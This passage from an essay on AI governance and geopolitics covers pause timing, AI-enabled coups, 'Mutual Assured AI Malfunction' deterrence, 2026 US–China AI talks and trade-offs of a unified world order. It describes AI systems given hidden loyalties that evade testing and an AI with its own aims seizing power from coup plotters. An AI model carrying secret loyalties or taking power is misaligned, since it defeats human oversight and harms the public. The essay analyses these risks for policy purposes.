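Critics attack the plan from opposite sides. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that it would help the power Amodei fears. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes the criticism of unrestrained racing but notes that Anthropic is winning the race, and doubts that the industry should police itself. An equal limit on everyone would tend to preserve the leader's position, so it matters a great deal whether a company or an accountable government sets the pace.

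People also disagree about when to pause. Some would wait until AI reaches human level, because they think it will not be catastrophically dangerous before then and could help with safety research afterwards. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, thinks that waiting would make an already difficult pause harder. By then there would presumably be more powerful chips in more places, and every participant would be closer to an enormous prize.

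### A small group that seizes power

The routes described so far at least begin with governments that are accountable to someone. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how a few people could use AI to seize power. A leader could have AI systems made loyal to him personally instead of to an institution. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, and the systems might keep that loyalty after the army and the civil service adopted them. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to the AI that is best at strategy, cyberwarfare or weapons design.

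A dictator with loyal machines would not need soldiers' support, so there would be few ways to remove him. A foreign power with comparable AI might overthrow him, or he might die without a successor whom the machines would obey.

He might also lose power to the AI. In a reply to *AI-enabled coups*, one reader points out that the plotters would have to trust AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use people to control it. An AI with its own aims could then seize power far more easily. If this is right, coups by people make an AI takeover more likely, and a company's leaders would be wrong to think that taking control was the way to prevent one.

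Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems would not affect all the AI they use. This applies the pluralists' principle within a single state. Forethought also suggests that developers could train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and could limit what even senior executives can do with it.

A coup could also follow any of the other routes, because a coalition, a multinational project or a treaty-enforcement agency would each concentrate powerful AI where a small group might seize it. Having many independent states would help contain a coup in one of them but would not prevent coups. Amodei warns that the world could split into autocratic blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with none able to conquer the others and each able to repress its own people indefinitely.

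### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

Rivals might be able to stop anyone from imposing an order. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no great power will let another build superintelligence, because the system would threaten rivals' survival if its builder kept control of it and everyone's survival if not. They predict that rivals will try to disable the project by covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They expect that an all-out American project to build superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation, and at worst to everyone's death.

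This would be a pluralist order based on fear, in which several powers remain and each could block the others' most ambitious projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that such a standoff differs from a race, because it slows both sides down, but warns that sabotage could escalate into war. If developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, their rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

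Developers have good reasons to adopt strong security, which keeps criminals and foreign spies from stealing AI models and makes coups harder. But it would also rule out the milder forms of sabotage and leave only the most dangerous one.

MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a government must act before the danger arrives, based on a guess about how close a foreign laboratory is to a breakthrough. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that one side wrongly concluded the other was about to break away, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten years would be about 40 per cent. The world would probably survive if the response were a cyberattack on a data centre, but it might not if only missiles would work. And if a breakthrough came from a better algorithm running on ordinary computers, there might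 be no obvious target. Deterrence could still give governments time to negotiate a treaty, but it is a poor permanent arrangement.

### Stopping once one side has won

Some people expect one power or coalition to gain military supremacy, whatever anyone prefers. They argue that the alternative is for hostile great powers to keep improving their AI forever without any of them getting far enough ahead to disarm the rest. They conclude that whoever wins, by treaty or by war, should stop developing more powerful AI for a long time, because the winner can no longer use the race as an excuse for haste.

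They think that AI could safely keep the peace well before anyone could safely build superintelligence. Peacekeeping systems would have the narrow job of stopping wars and preventing people from building terrible weapons or smarter AI. A system that designed its own successors would have to pass on good values through many generations of change, some of which no human might understand. To keep the world from stagnating, the winner could set a date for development to resume, perhaps a century later.

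Like Russell's forecast, which failed, this one relies on the claim that no balance of power can last. Its supporters point out that the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 states in 1648 and that a handful of countries now occupy the same land. But states do not always merge, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193 since 1945. A power can also lead the world for decades without being able to impose an order on it. In 2000, the United States was far stronger than any other country, yet it could not safely have disarmed Russia or China, both of which had nuclear weapons.

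The advice to stop makes sense even if supremacy is less likely than its supporters think, but nobody outside could make the winner follow it. The winner's leaders would have just won by building ever more powerful AI. The public would probably be grateful to them, and their advisers, both human and AI, would probably favor continuing. To make the peace stable, the leaders would also need guards too strong for any country to switch off. If those guards later misjudged their task, the countries they protected could not remove them.

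### What governments agreed to in 2026

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union at least negotiated over common ownership of the dangerous parts of an industry. The United States and China took much smaller steps in 2026. On 24 September, President Trump received President Xi at the White House. They launched a dialogue on AI but left Taiwan and competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. The two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The channel would not restrain either country, but it could keep an accident from looking like an attack,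 which would be especially useful if each side were ready to sabotage the other.

In the United States, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. The government chose a milder measure. In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

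Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. "Involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to switching on a system that chooses them.

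On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, a new American rule on chips took effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using overseas data centres to access chips they could not import. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that one of these laboratories, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts list the new curbs among the threats to the improvement in relations.

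The chip rule denies resources to rivals, as Amodei's entente would, but the summits have produced few of the rewards that the entente would offer them for cooperating. Rivals have shown they can agree to talk and to warn each other of accidents, but neither government has announced a way to inspect the other's AI projects, which a treaty or a shared project would need. A unified order by consent therefore looks remote for now, and one that a winner imposes looks more likely than it would if the talks had gone further.

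### Whether refusing leaves the field to someone worse

Pluralists who accept the objection may refuse to help plan a unified order, but a single power might win anyway, as Bostrom's case for an early singleton implies. Those pluralists would then have had little influence on whether its rule was fair, limited and temporary. A government that wins without a plan for sharing power may also find it easiest to keep that power.

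This answer is strong if someone is likely to unify the world anyway, and weak if planning for a good unified order makes unification much more likely. Suppose, on a scale from 0 to 100, that a plural world is worth 60, a good unified order 80 and a bad one 0. Suppose also that if nobody aims for a good unified order, there is a 30 per cent chance that some power unifies the world, and a one in five chance that such a power would govern well. The average outcome is then worth about 47.

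Now suppose that people do aim for a good unified order, and that this raises the chance of a winner governing well from 20 to 50 per cent. Their effort is worthwhile as long as it does not raise the chance of unification above 66 per cent. If it raises the chance of governing well only to 30 per cent, the limit is about 37 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a modest improvement in the likely winner justifies only a small increase in the chance of unification.

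Americans and Chinese would also disagree about which winner would govern well. If each side strengthens its own candidate, their efforts may cancel out, leaving only a faster race and a greater chance that somebody ends up ruling everyone. Measures that help no particular contender would be a safer start, such as tests for secret loyalties in AI systems, expiry dates for new international bodies, and a working channel for reporting accidents. Even governments that hope nobody ever unifies the world can adopt these.
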